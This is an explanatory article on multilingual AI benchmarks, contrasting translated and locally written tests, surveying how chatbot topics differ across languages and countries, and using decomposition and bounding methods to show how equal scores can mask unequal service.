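# Multilingual benchmarks, topic differences between languages, and claims of equal performance

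## What does a multilingual benchmark measure?

A multilingual benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system works in more than one language. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks for each language, an answer key and a rule for marking. Most current ones test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers cite the results when they release a model, customers use them to choose one, and researchers use them to find which languages models handle badly.

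Many of these tests are based on one English test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which dates from 2020. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) note in *Global MMLU* that its makers compiled it from English-language sources and that machine translations of it have become a common way to test models in other languages.

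### Accuracy and the language gap

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions asked

A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Scores are also less precise on shorter tests. With 250 questions, one answer moves the score by 0.4 percentage points, and a model whose true accuracy is 90% can easily score three points higher or lower, depending on which questions the test contains. If every language has the same questions, some of this variation cancels out in comparisons between languages.

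A language gap is the difference in score between two languages, or between a model's best and worst language. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on identical questions in 29 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released that year, answered 79.8% of the questions correctly in English and 53.4% in Yoruba, a gap of 26.4 points. English was its best language and Wolof its worst, at 43.2%, a gap of 36.6 points.

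Some developers instead report a model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* documentation does this for 14 languages. Claude Fable 5.2's lowest score is 98.5%, in Yoruba, where the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. Readers cannot convert these ratios to gaps in percentage points because the page omits the English accuracy. Anthropic also excludes questions that went unanswered or that safety filters blocked. These make up to 1.7% of the total for any one score, which is about as large as Fable 5.2's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba. Still, the strongest models now do nearly as well in these languages as in English on this kind of test, which makes it more important to know what the test covers.

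### One score per language, or one for all

A developer with results in 29 languages can report 29 scores or one pooled score, which is computed over questions from several languages or topics together. The table shows how large the differences within a pooled score can be. It gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models that Xuan and colleagues tested. The last row was calculated by subtracting their scores.

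| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score, 29 languages | 72.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| German | 76.4 | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| Best minus worst language | 36.6 | 24.3 | 44.0 |

Each of the 29 languages counts equally toward the pooled score, regardless of how many speakers it has, so a model's result in any one language has little effect on the total. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are 0.6 points apart on the pooled score but 21.7 points apart in Wolof. If GPT-4.1 had failed every Wolof question, its pooled score would have dropped by only 1.5 points.

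Separate scores for each language solve this problem, but each score still pools results across topics. An MMLU score for Swahili combines law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects in the proportions that the makers of the English test chose. These proportions are the test's topic mix, and a translated test has the same mix in every language.

### Translating, adapting and writing locally

Test makers can translate an existing test, adapt it, or write a new one in each language. To see the difference, suppose the original test has an arithmetic question in English, the target language is Swahili, and the intended users live in Kenya.

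| Version | Question (Swahili versions shown in English) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| English original | Emily sells 12 cups of lemonade at 2 dollars each. The lemons cost her 6 dollars. How much does she have left? | 18 dollars |
| Translated | The same text in Swahili, still with Emily, lemonade and dollars | 18 dollars |
| Adapted | Neema sells 12 glasses of sugarcane juice at 50 shillings each. The cane cost her 150 shillings. How much does she have left? | 450 shillings |
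| Written locally | A matatu (a shared minibus) carries 14 passengers. Eleven ride to the end and pay 50 shillings each; three get off halfway and pay 30 each. How much does the conductor collect? | 640 shillings |

A translated benchmark is a test written in one language, usually English, and translated into others, so that every language gets the same questions. The translators may be people, machines, or people who correct a machine's draft. The method is cheap for the number of languages it covers. Xuan and colleagues had one language model translate and revise their questions, had other models check the result, and asked professional translators to rate samples in 15 languages. The whole project, including testing models, cost close to $80,000, or roughly 23 cents per question in each language.

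Adaptation keeps the task and changes the setting. In the example, the steps of the calculation stay the same, but the adapter had to multiply every price by 25 because two shillings is too little for juice in Kenya. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) had three language models adapt 60 English word problems for speakers of seven languages in India, Pakistan and Italy, and argues that the choice of model shapes the names, places and objects in the adapted problems. New names and currencies can therefore make a question look local without making it familiar to local people. The setting can also affect the score. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) created six regional variants of GSM8K, an English collection of school mathematics problems, and found that models' results changed even though the mathematics stayed the same.

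When a test's content is tied to a place, adapting it means deciding which questions to keep, change or drop. *KoBBQ* (2023) is a Korean version of BBQ, an English test for social bias. Four native Korean authors reviewed the original question templates. They dropped those that did not represent the Korean context and kept those whose stereotype also exists in Korea. Where the stereotype exists in Korea but is about a different group, they changed the group with the help of a large public survey. They then wrote new templates. As a result, the two tests share only some of their questions.

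A locally written benchmark has questions written separately in each language, about matters relevant to its speakers. The matatu question, for example, has no English original. Test makers often collect such questions from existing local sources. *Gold vs. Translation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), uses tests that include 668 questions from Danish citizenship and residence exams, 1,614 from Estonian school exams and 3,600 from the quizzes of Norway's public broadcaster. Other benchmarks, such as *MSQA* (2026), use new questions based on local evidence. It has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, each with one answer that can be checked. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), tests curated directly in the target language take too much money and time to build and run for frequent or large-scale use. Because the questions differ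 between languages, scores of 80% on the Estonian exams and 70% on the Norwegian quizzes do not establish a ten-point gap between the languages.

### Translated tests in common use

Four translated benchmarks come up again and again.

- **MMMLU** is OpenAI's version of the MMLU test questions in 14 languages, the work of professional translators, as Makaryan reports in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (2024).
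- **MGSM** consists of 250 problems from GSM8K in ten languages, which the researchers behind *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) translated by hand.
- **Belebele** is a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants, and the only one of seven general benchmarks reviewed in *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) that covers 23 of the 24 official EU languages.
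- **Global MMLU** covers 42 languages including English, with professional translators involved in 14 of them, crowdsourced translations in 11 and machine translation in 16, and it marks which questions in a sample need knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

### How much testing rests on translation

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 51 public benchmarks from the research literature, leaderboards and community repositories. Because 22 of the 51 bundle several datasets or reuse older ones, the audit splits them into their component datasets, which gives 242 datasets in 219 languages. It then counts each pairing of a dataset with a language once, even if the pairing appears in several benchmarks.

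A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the papers and recorded whether each dataset's content was translated, whether native speakers had helped annotate it, and whether it reflected the place where people speak the language. The model had to give a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each entry. Human reviewers then checked the entries against the original papers and corrected any errors.

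Of all the dataset-language pairs, 56% were translated from English, 36% were natively written and 8% were partly adapted. The researchers chose the 51 benchmarks rather than sampling them at random, so these shares describe the better-known tests more than the field as a whole. Datasets for Europe and East Asia depend most on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share of natively written material because some projects built tests for African languages from the start. When Uppadhyay and colleagues grouped languages by the amount of digital resources available, the group with the fewest resources had the lowest share of natively written data, about 20%, compared with about 40% for the group with the most.

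The audit also covered 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual test in 35% of them. No test appeared in more than four releases. The most common were MGSM, FLORES-200 (a translation test) and INCLUDE (a collection of local exam questions). Apart from INCLUDE, developers rarely cited locally written tests.

An earlier survey seems to contradict the main finding. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024, excluding English-only benchmarks, and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks used original-language content. The results differ largely because the two studies count different units. Wu and colleagues count each benchmark once, whether it is a set of Korean exam questions or a test translated into 40 languages, and many of their benchmarks exist in a single language.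 The audit counts each language version separately, so the Korean set still counts once but the translated test counts 40 times.

Counting tests and counting test-language pairs can give very different results. With six local tests in one language each and four translated tests in 20 languages each, local tests make up 60% of the tests but only 6 of the 86 test-language pairs, or 7%. The audit's data shift in the same direction. By dataset, 53% are original, 35% are translated from English, and the rest are adapted or mixed. For a claim about many languages at once, the count of pairs is more informative because it shows what kind of test usually produces the score for a given language.

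### From equal scores to equal service

Suppose a model scores 88% in both English and Swahili on a translated benchmark. If the translation is sound, we can conclude that the model handles these particular questions equally well in both languages. People often also conclude that it serves English and Swahili speakers equally well, which requires the further assumption that the questions fairly represent what each language community wants from the system. A language community here means the people who use a system in a given language, which is not the same as a country or a culture. Swahili speakers live in several countries, and many also use English.

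On its web page for *Global MMLU*, Cohere says it sorts the benchmark's questions by the cultural knowledge they require in order to uncover bias and make sure that models "work equally well across all communities and contexts". Sorting can reveal that a test leans towards one culture, but it cannot show what people in other communities would have asked. Anthropic is more careful and advises customers to test the languages that matter for their own use.

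If the premise fails, there is a topic mismatch between the test and the community. This is a separate problem from bad translation, although the two often occur together. A translation error changes a question's meaning, makes it unclear or leaves it in stilted wording. Thellmann and colleagues call whether machine translation is good enough the "channel question" and observe that most earlier work deals with it. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) is a recent example, an automated quality check of a suite of tests in 20 European languages. Better translators can fix translation errors, but a question about American accounting rules still tests knowledge of those rules when it is translated flawlessly into Swahili. The trade news site Slator reports that professional translators and translation students worked on EU MMLU, a new benchmark from the European Commission, without AI drafts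 and revised one another's texts. The benchmark's topics still come from MMLU.

Mistranslations and topic mismatches affect scores differently. A mistranslated question usually lowers a model's score in only one language, so it tends to appear as a gap between languages, though stilted wording can sometimes raise the score instead. A topic mismatch may not affect the gap at all, because every language has the same questions. A model can score the same in every language even if the test contains nothing that Swahili speakers commonly ask about.

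## Do speakers of different languages ask about different things?

Yes, though they differ more in subject matter than in the kind of help they want. In the large languages that researchers have compared, people ask chatbots to write texts, answer questions and help with code, but the subjects are often local. People who post their chats in Turkish ask about Atatürk and the football club Fenerbahçe, those who post in Portuguese ask about Brazilian elections, and care for elderly people comes up unusually often in Japanese and Chinese. It is harder to tell how large these differences are, because most usage figures describe countries rather than languages and all of them leave out people who do not use chatbots.

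### Language, country and community

A usage log can show which language someone wrote in, which country they wrote from, or both, but neither is a reliable guide to the other. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their chats. English accounts for 52.9% of the turns (a turn is one request and its reply), but only about 27% of users' internet addresses are in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The two figures count different things, but a gap this large suggests that many people wrote in English from countries where it is not the main language.

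People who share a language also ask about different places. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Jin and Thilakarathna, 2026) analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. The conversations were in several languages, and those about Australian matters often concerned the country's laws, regulators, schools and public services. A test of American law would not cover these questions, even though most Australians could read it without translation.

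Country figures have the opposite weakness because they combine speakers of different languages. A figure for India, for example, can hide large differences between people who write in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and English.

### Similar tasks in six languages

The main evidence against a difference comes from Wu and colleagues, who also sorted requests in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian by category. They used 10,000 requests per language from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. Writing was the largest category in all six languages and made up 30% to 45% of requests. Commonsense reasoning and programming were among the top three in almost every language, and mathematics made up 3% to 7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people use language models for similar purposes across these languages.

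The conclusion holds for broad types of task, but these categories contain little information about topics. A letter to a landlord in Moscow and a letter to the tax office in Madrid both count as writing, but a model needs different knowledge for each. The six languages are also among those that current models serve best, so the result may not extend to Yoruba or Swahili.

The people in these collections are unusual too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. English made up 76.3% of a sample of Chatbot Arena conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users, according to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026). In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) sorted 182,330 WildChat conversations by topic and found that about 14% involved fan fiction and crossovers between fictional worlds. American college football came up in 1,012 conversations and cricket in 60, which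 doesn't reflect the interests of sports fans worldwide.

How researchers clean the data also matters. After Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, very long conversations and people with fewer than ten interactions, English made up 68% of the conversations and Chinese less than 4%. In the original release, English made up 53% of the turns and Chinese 13%.

### Different subjects in Claude conversations

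Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, used much narrower topics. Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. The researchers applied it to a million conversations from the free and paid consumer versions, excluding business customers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each conversation is about and leaves out private details. The system also records the language.
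2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a description. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or that contain private information.
4. The system arranges the remaining clusters, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.

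The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated in several languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

For comparisons between languages, they calculated a prevalence ratio for each cluster:

prevalence ratio = language's share of the cluster ÷ language's share of all conversations

Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations are in Japanese, or 5%. If 1,000 conversations are about elder care and 150 of these are in Japanese, the Japanese share of the cluster is 15%, and the ratio of 15% to 5% is 3. Elder care is three times as common in Japanese conversations as in the whole sample, but it makes up only 150 of the 50,000 Japanese conversations, or 0.3%. A high ratio therefore shows that a topic is distinctive for a language, but not that speakers of that language ask about it often.

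Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters with unusually large shares of Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. They found that topics more common outside English included economic theories and their applications, ageing populations and elder care, and anime and manga. Elder care was unusually common in both Japanese and Chinese.

These results show only the direction of the differences between languages, not their overall size, because the researchers picked out clusters with unusual language shares. Several clusters can also cover the same subject with different mixes of languages. The rule against small clusters protects privacy, but it probably removes more of the distinctive topics of small language communities than of large ones. Tamkin and colleagues leave a fuller comparison to later work.

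### What people post in 14 languages

Local subjects are more prominent in chats that people choose to publish. For *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) extracted 507,714 ChatGPT exchanges from screenshots posted on Twitter (now X) in 14 languages up to May 2023. They translated the exchanges into English and used software to group the prompts by topic.

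Some topics were common in several languages. Medical questions were among the top five in Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Indonesian, and jokes were in the top five in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Other topics were specific to speakers of one language. Four of the top five topics in Turkish were about Turkey or Turkish identity, and the fifth was earthquakes. The Chinese list included Chinese history, the payment services Alipay and WeChat, and Xi Jinping. French users asked about pensions in France.

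The researchers also classified the exchanges by purpose. Chinese users increasingly used ChatGPT as a search engine, while Italian users asked more often for help with tasks and for humour.

But screenshots are a poor guide to everyday use. People tend to post what is funny, surprising or political, and few would share a private question, such as one about a rash. Twitter is blocked in mainland China, so most Chinese speakers are missing from the data. The software also assigned no topic to 53.9% of the exchanges. As with Clio, the lists show which subjects are distinctive to each community, but not what share of its requests they make up.

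### The same conversations, sorted twice

Researchers who find similar uses and those who find different ones may both be right about the same people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their chat histories, then sorted the resulting 202,590 conversations in two ways.

They began with OpenAI's list of 24 topics. The results resembled the company's worldwide figures, with 28.8% of conversations in practical guidance, 22.0% in seeking information and 21.5% in writing. These categories are broad. Practical guidance, for example, covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

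The researchers then used software to cluster each country's conversations without a fixed list, and the countries looked much less alike. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil and did not reach the top 15 anywhere else.

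Some of the differences between countries are probably overstated. Religion appears as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but the software built each country's clusters separately, and the researchers then combined them by keywords in the clusters' names. Religious questions from other countries could have ended up in other clusters. In one conversation the researchers describe, a Brazilian user pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation.

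The sample also affects the results. All participants came from a website that pays people for small online jobs, which may explain why earning money online was a leading topic in India and Pakistan. In India, 77% of participants were men and the median age was 25, while in Brazil, 45% were men and the median age was 32. Age and gender may therefore explain part of the difference between the two countries.

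### How large are the differences?

Developers have published more data by country than by language. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents the company's first country-by-country figures on what people use ChatGPT for, drawn from consumer accounts. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) gives earlier OpenAI figures for India. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 compares Claude use by country. The table shows some of these results alongside those from the donated chat histories.

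| Topic | Higher figure | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and earning money | India, 17.7% | Nigeria, 3.3% | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
| Health | Brazil, 17.3% | India, 10.1% | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
| Images and other media | Brazil and Colombia, over 10% | World, 7.8% | OpenAI |
| Coding questions | India, nearly 3 times the rate | Median country | Rediff |
| Translation and language learning | Brazil, about 6 times the rate | World average | Anthropic |

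Where the sources give shares, the gaps range from about 2 to 14 percentage points. The multiples look larger, but they have the same weakness as Clio's ratios. India's rate of coding questions is nearly three times the median, yet programming made up only 7.6% of the Indian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. Brazilians use Claude for translation relatively often, but Anthropic found that software development was the most common use in every country it tracked, including Brazil.

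Income accounts for some of the variation. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations between Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories, from April to September 2024. Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of these places, and its share tended to be higher where income per person was lower (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 means a perfectly opposite order). Leisure's share tended to be higher where income was higher (0.69).

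Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations: students may be the first to adopt chatbots in poorer countries, workers in richer countries may pay for a different service, or needs may really differ. Only a real difference in needs would justify a permanently different topic mix in a test.

Differences between chatbots can be larger than those between countries. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five services. Requests for information made up 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which works much like a search engine, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. If speakers of one language prefer Perplexity, researchers comparing languages across services could mistake that preference for a difference between languages. Japanese is the second most common language in ShareChat, at 18.0%, and every language after it is below 3%. In WildChat,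 Chinese and Russian rank second and third, so the way researchers collect conversations affects which communities they see.

Use also varies within countries and over time. Business Today (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing four times as much coding use in India's leading cities as in its lagging regions, and up to 30 times as much data analysis. Some of this difference may reflect heavier overall use in those cities. According to The Decoder, personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of Claude use in the three months to February 2026. That shift is about as large as the gap between Brazil and India on health, so two-year-old data on a community's topic mix may be out of date.

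### People who use several languages

Many people choose their language to suit the subject, so even a log that records language perfectly can be misleading. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations in which users wanted a task done with those in which they shared feelings or reflections. The table gives the percentage of each kind that was in English.

| | Tasks | Feelings and reflections |
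|---|---|---|
| India | 88.6 | 68.7 |
| Nigeria | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Pakistan | 86.7 | 73.9 |

Topic explains most of the gap. When the researchers compared conversations within the same topic, the median difference shrank to 0.8 points. For instance, Indian conversations about health were in English about 68% of the time whether or not the user was expressing feelings. These percentages are approximate because language-identification software often mislabels Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters.

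*Beyond Bilingual* (2026) reports a more direct test with people who speak Papiamento (the creole language of Aruba, Bonaire and Curaçao), Dutch, English and Spanish. Each participant had one conversation with a chatbot about university and one about culture. English dominated both conversations, but participants used more Papiamento in the one about culture. When asked about their habits outside the experiment, 59.5% said they used Dutch for university matters and 83.3% said they used Papiamento with friends.

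The topics people ask about in a language differ from the topics that matter to its speakers. An accountant in Chennai might ask about tax rules in English and about a parent's diabetes in Tamil. A log of the accountant's Tamil conversations would include only the diabetes questions, so a developer who built a Tamil test from it would leave out tax. That is reasonable if the accountant prefers English for work. But if the accountant switched to English because the system answered tax questions badly in Tamil, the test would miss that failure.

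### Questions that never reach the logs

Daepp and Slaughter found signs that poor model performance keeps people from using their own languages. They compared how often Copilot users wrote in each language with models' average scores in that language on MMLU-ProX, the translated test by Xuan and colleagues. Languages with scores below about 65%, even Arabic, were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. The five African languages on the test averaged 41.3% and were almost absent from the conversations.

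Some Copilot users switched to English. In much of Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Other people avoid AI instead of switching to English. Daepp and Slaughter cite research that found AI adoption was 20% lower than expected in countries where languages with few digital resources predominate, after accounting for income, demographics and internet access.

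None of this proves that bad answers caused the low use. A language with little text online is likely to have weak models and few speakers who are used to writing it on a computer. Early users may also have been more educated, and more comfortable in English, than their neighbours. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment. If people write more in a language soon after models improve in it, poor quality had probably discouraged them.

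Such an experiment should be possible now. The Copilot data are from 2024, and on translated tests the strongest models have since come close to scoring as well in Yoruba as in English. New logs could show whether Yoruba speakers have started to use the language more, and for what. The logs would still leave out people who reach AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine, whom Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not observe either. A lack of questions about farming or medicine in old logs is weak evidence that nobody wanted to ask them if models worked badly in that language until recently.

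## How can equal scores go with unequal service?

A model can score the same in two languages and still serve one community much worse than the other if it is weak on topics that this community often asks about and the test omits. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be and how much of it a translated test can detect.

### One model, two averages

The calculation uses three quantities:

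- **a(l,t)** is the model's accuracy in language l on topic t.
- **b(t)** is the share of the benchmark's questions that concern topic t.
- **w(l,t)** is the share of requests in language l that concern topic t.

To get an overall score, multiply the accuracy on each topic by the topic's share and add up the results:

benchmark score in l = sum over topics of b(t) × a(l,t)

usage-weighted score in l = sum over topics of w(l,t) × a(l,t)

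Both formulas use the same accuracies and differ only in the weights. The following invented example compares English with a language L. All figures are percentages.

| Topic | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, L | Share of benchmark | Share of English requests | Share of requests in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90 | 88 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| US and European institutions | 90 | 88 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
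| Institutions of the country where L is spoken | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The benchmark scores are 90% in English and 88% in L, so a developer might well report that the model works almost equally well in both. The usage-weighted scores are much further apart:

English: 0.50 × 90 + 0.45 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88

L: 0.40 × 88 + 0.10 × 88 + 0.50 × 50 = 69

The gap is 19 points instead of two. Switching to English would hardly help speakers of L, because the model answers questions about their country's institutions just as poorly in English. They get worse service because half of their requests are about the model's weakest topic. If accuracy on each topic were the same in L as in English, both benchmark scores would be 90%, but the usage-weighted score in L would still be 70%.

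### Where the 19 points come from

Demographers have long had a similar problem with death rates. A country with an older population can have more deaths per thousand people even if its people are no more likely to die at any given age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that separates the part of such a difference due to the rates within each group from the part due to the make-up of the population. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression method for the same purpose in 1973, and Oaxaca used his to estimate wage discrimination against women.

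Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, warn that the now common name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition" can mislead, because Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two methods give the same result when each outcome has only two possible values and the explanatory factors are categories. Answers marked right or wrong and sorted by topic meet both conditions.

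Applied to the language gap, Kitagawa's formulas are:

accuracy part = sum over topics of (average of the two communities' shares) × (accuracy in English − accuracy in L)

mix part = sum over topics of (average of the two accuracies) × (share in English − share in L)

| Topic | Accuracy part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 | 89 × 0.10 = 8.90 |
| US and European institutions | 0.275 × 2 = 0.55 | 89 × 0.35 = 31.15 |
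| Institutions of L's country | 0.275 × 0 = 0 | 50 × (−0.45) = −22.50 |
| Total | 1.45 | 17.55 |

About 1.5 of the 19 points therefore come from lower accuracy in L and 17.5 from the difference in topic mix. In the last column, only the total has a clear meaning. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones would change every topic's contribution to the mix part, but the total would still be 17.55 points in English speakers' favour.

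Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only rates and proportions, not records of individuals. If a developer published the accuracy and the share of requests for each topic, outsiders could do the calculation without seeing anyone's chats.

Averaging the two communities is a convention, and we could instead use L's shares in the accuracy part and the English accuracies in the mix part. The accuracy part is then 1.0 points and the mix part 18.0. With the English shares and L's accuracies, they are 1.9 and 17.1. The conclusion is the same each time, but that is not guaranteed. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of a set of intensive-care data. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part of the split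 in 27 subsets, though only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

The same thing can happen with languages if the model's better topic in English is its worse topic in L. Suppose it scores 90% on law and 80% on health in English, but 70% on law and 80% on health in L. Law makes up 60% of requests in English and 40% in L, and health makes up the rest. The total gap is 10 points. The difference in topic mix adds two points to the gap when calculated with the English accuracies, but subtracts two when calculated with L's. Kitagawa's average of the two results is zero, which hides their opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both.

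### What a translated test can detect

On a translated test, the gap between English and L is:

benchmark gap = sum over topics of b(t) × (accuracy in English − accuracy in L)

This formula has no mix part because the topic shares are the same in both languages. A translated test therefore cannot detect 17.5 of the 19 points, however many questions it has.

The benchmark gap resembles the accuracy part, but it weights each topic by its share of the test instead of its share of people's requests. This makes little difference here (2.0 points instead of 1.45), because the model's shortfall in L is the same on both tested topics. In other cases the benchmark gap can be much larger or smaller than the accuracy part.

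If accuracy in L on local institutions were 30% instead of 50%, the usage-weighted score in L would fall from 69% to 59%, and the accuracy part of the gap would rise from 1.5 to about 7 points. The benchmark scores would stay at 90% and 88%. If local accuracy instead stayed at 50% and accuracy in L on US and European institutions fell to 78%, the benchmark gap would triple to six points, but speakers of L would lose only one point of usage-weighted accuracy, because they rarely ask about these institutions. Developers who used the benchmark to decide what to fix would work on this problem and overlook the more harmful one.

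None of this settles whether the mix part is unfair to speakers of L, which is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

### What scores reveal about untested topics

The decomposition requires an accuracy figure for every topic in both languages, and developers often lack one for local topics. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses a similar problem with prediction models that do worse in a new population. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers compare accuracy directly only on the kinds of people common in both states, and use a separate term for the kinds common in Maryland but rare or absent in the West Virginia data.

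Even if nobody has tested a topic, the developer can calculate the best and worst cases for the usage-weighted score. Suppose the developer knows what speakers of L ask about but has only the translated test. Half of their requests concern tested topics, where the model is 88% accurate, and these contribute 0.50 × 88 = 44 points to the score. The other half concern local institutions, which the test does not cover. Accuracy there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so these requests contribute between 0 and 50 points. The usage-weighted score therefore lies between 44% and 94%.

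Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, give the general rule for averages with missing data. If p is the share of cases with known outcomes and μ is their average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

μp ≤ overall average ≤ μp + (1 − p)

With μ = 0.88 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.44 and 0.94. The width of the range, 1 − p, is the share of requests on untested topics. Another thousand science questions would make the 88% figure more precise but would leave the range about as wide. To narrow it, the developer has to test the model on local institutions.

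To calculate this range, the developer must also know the accuracy on each tested topic. A total of 88% could mean 80% on science and 100% on US and European institutions, or 100% on science and 70% on institutions. Someone who saw only the total would have to widen the range to between 42% and 97%.

The test covers 95% of English requests, so the usage-weighted score for English lies between 85.5% and 90.5%. English speakers could therefore be from 46.5 points ahead of speakers of L to 8.5 points behind them. Statisticians have often found such ranges too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative.

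These bounds can still be informative if the untested share is small. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies the same idea to medical and social experiments, using estimates where the data allow them and worst-case limits elsewhere. It shows that the resulting bounds can rule out an effect of zero. Similarly, if a test covered 90% of requests in L and the model got 60% of those right, its usage-weighted score would be between 54% and 64%. That range is well below the worst case for English, so the test would show that speakers of L get worse service.

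Near-equality is harder to prove than a large gap. The range of possible differences between two languages is as wide as the sum of their untested shares. Without further assumptions, a developer can show that the difference is under five points in either direction only if that sum is less than 10%, and here it is 55%.

Developers can narrow the range by making assumptions. Anyone who treats the benchmark score of 88% as the usage-weighted score assumes that the model is just as accurate on the untested topics. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2003) calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

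A weaker assumption is that accuracy on untested topics is within 20 points of accuracy on tested ones. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) relies on a related idea, smoothness, which means that similar cases have similar outcomes. The 20-point assumption narrows the range for L to between 78% and 94%. This range excludes the true score of 69% because the model is 38 points less accurate on local institutions than on the tested topics. The benchmark results could not reveal the mistake because, as Manski notes, the data cannot refute an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes.

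### The reverse error in pooled scores

When each language has its own test, the tests can differ in their mix of topics, and the model can then score lower in the language it handles better. Here is another invented example, with languages P and Q.

| | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Share of easy questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
| Q | 85% | 45% | 20% | 53% |

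The model is five points more accurate in Q on both kinds of question, but its overall score is 19 points lower because most of the questions in the Q test are hard. In the decomposition, the higher accuracy raises Q's relative score by five points, and the harder mix of questions lowers it by 24.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, and Edward Simpson discussed it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of recorded cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

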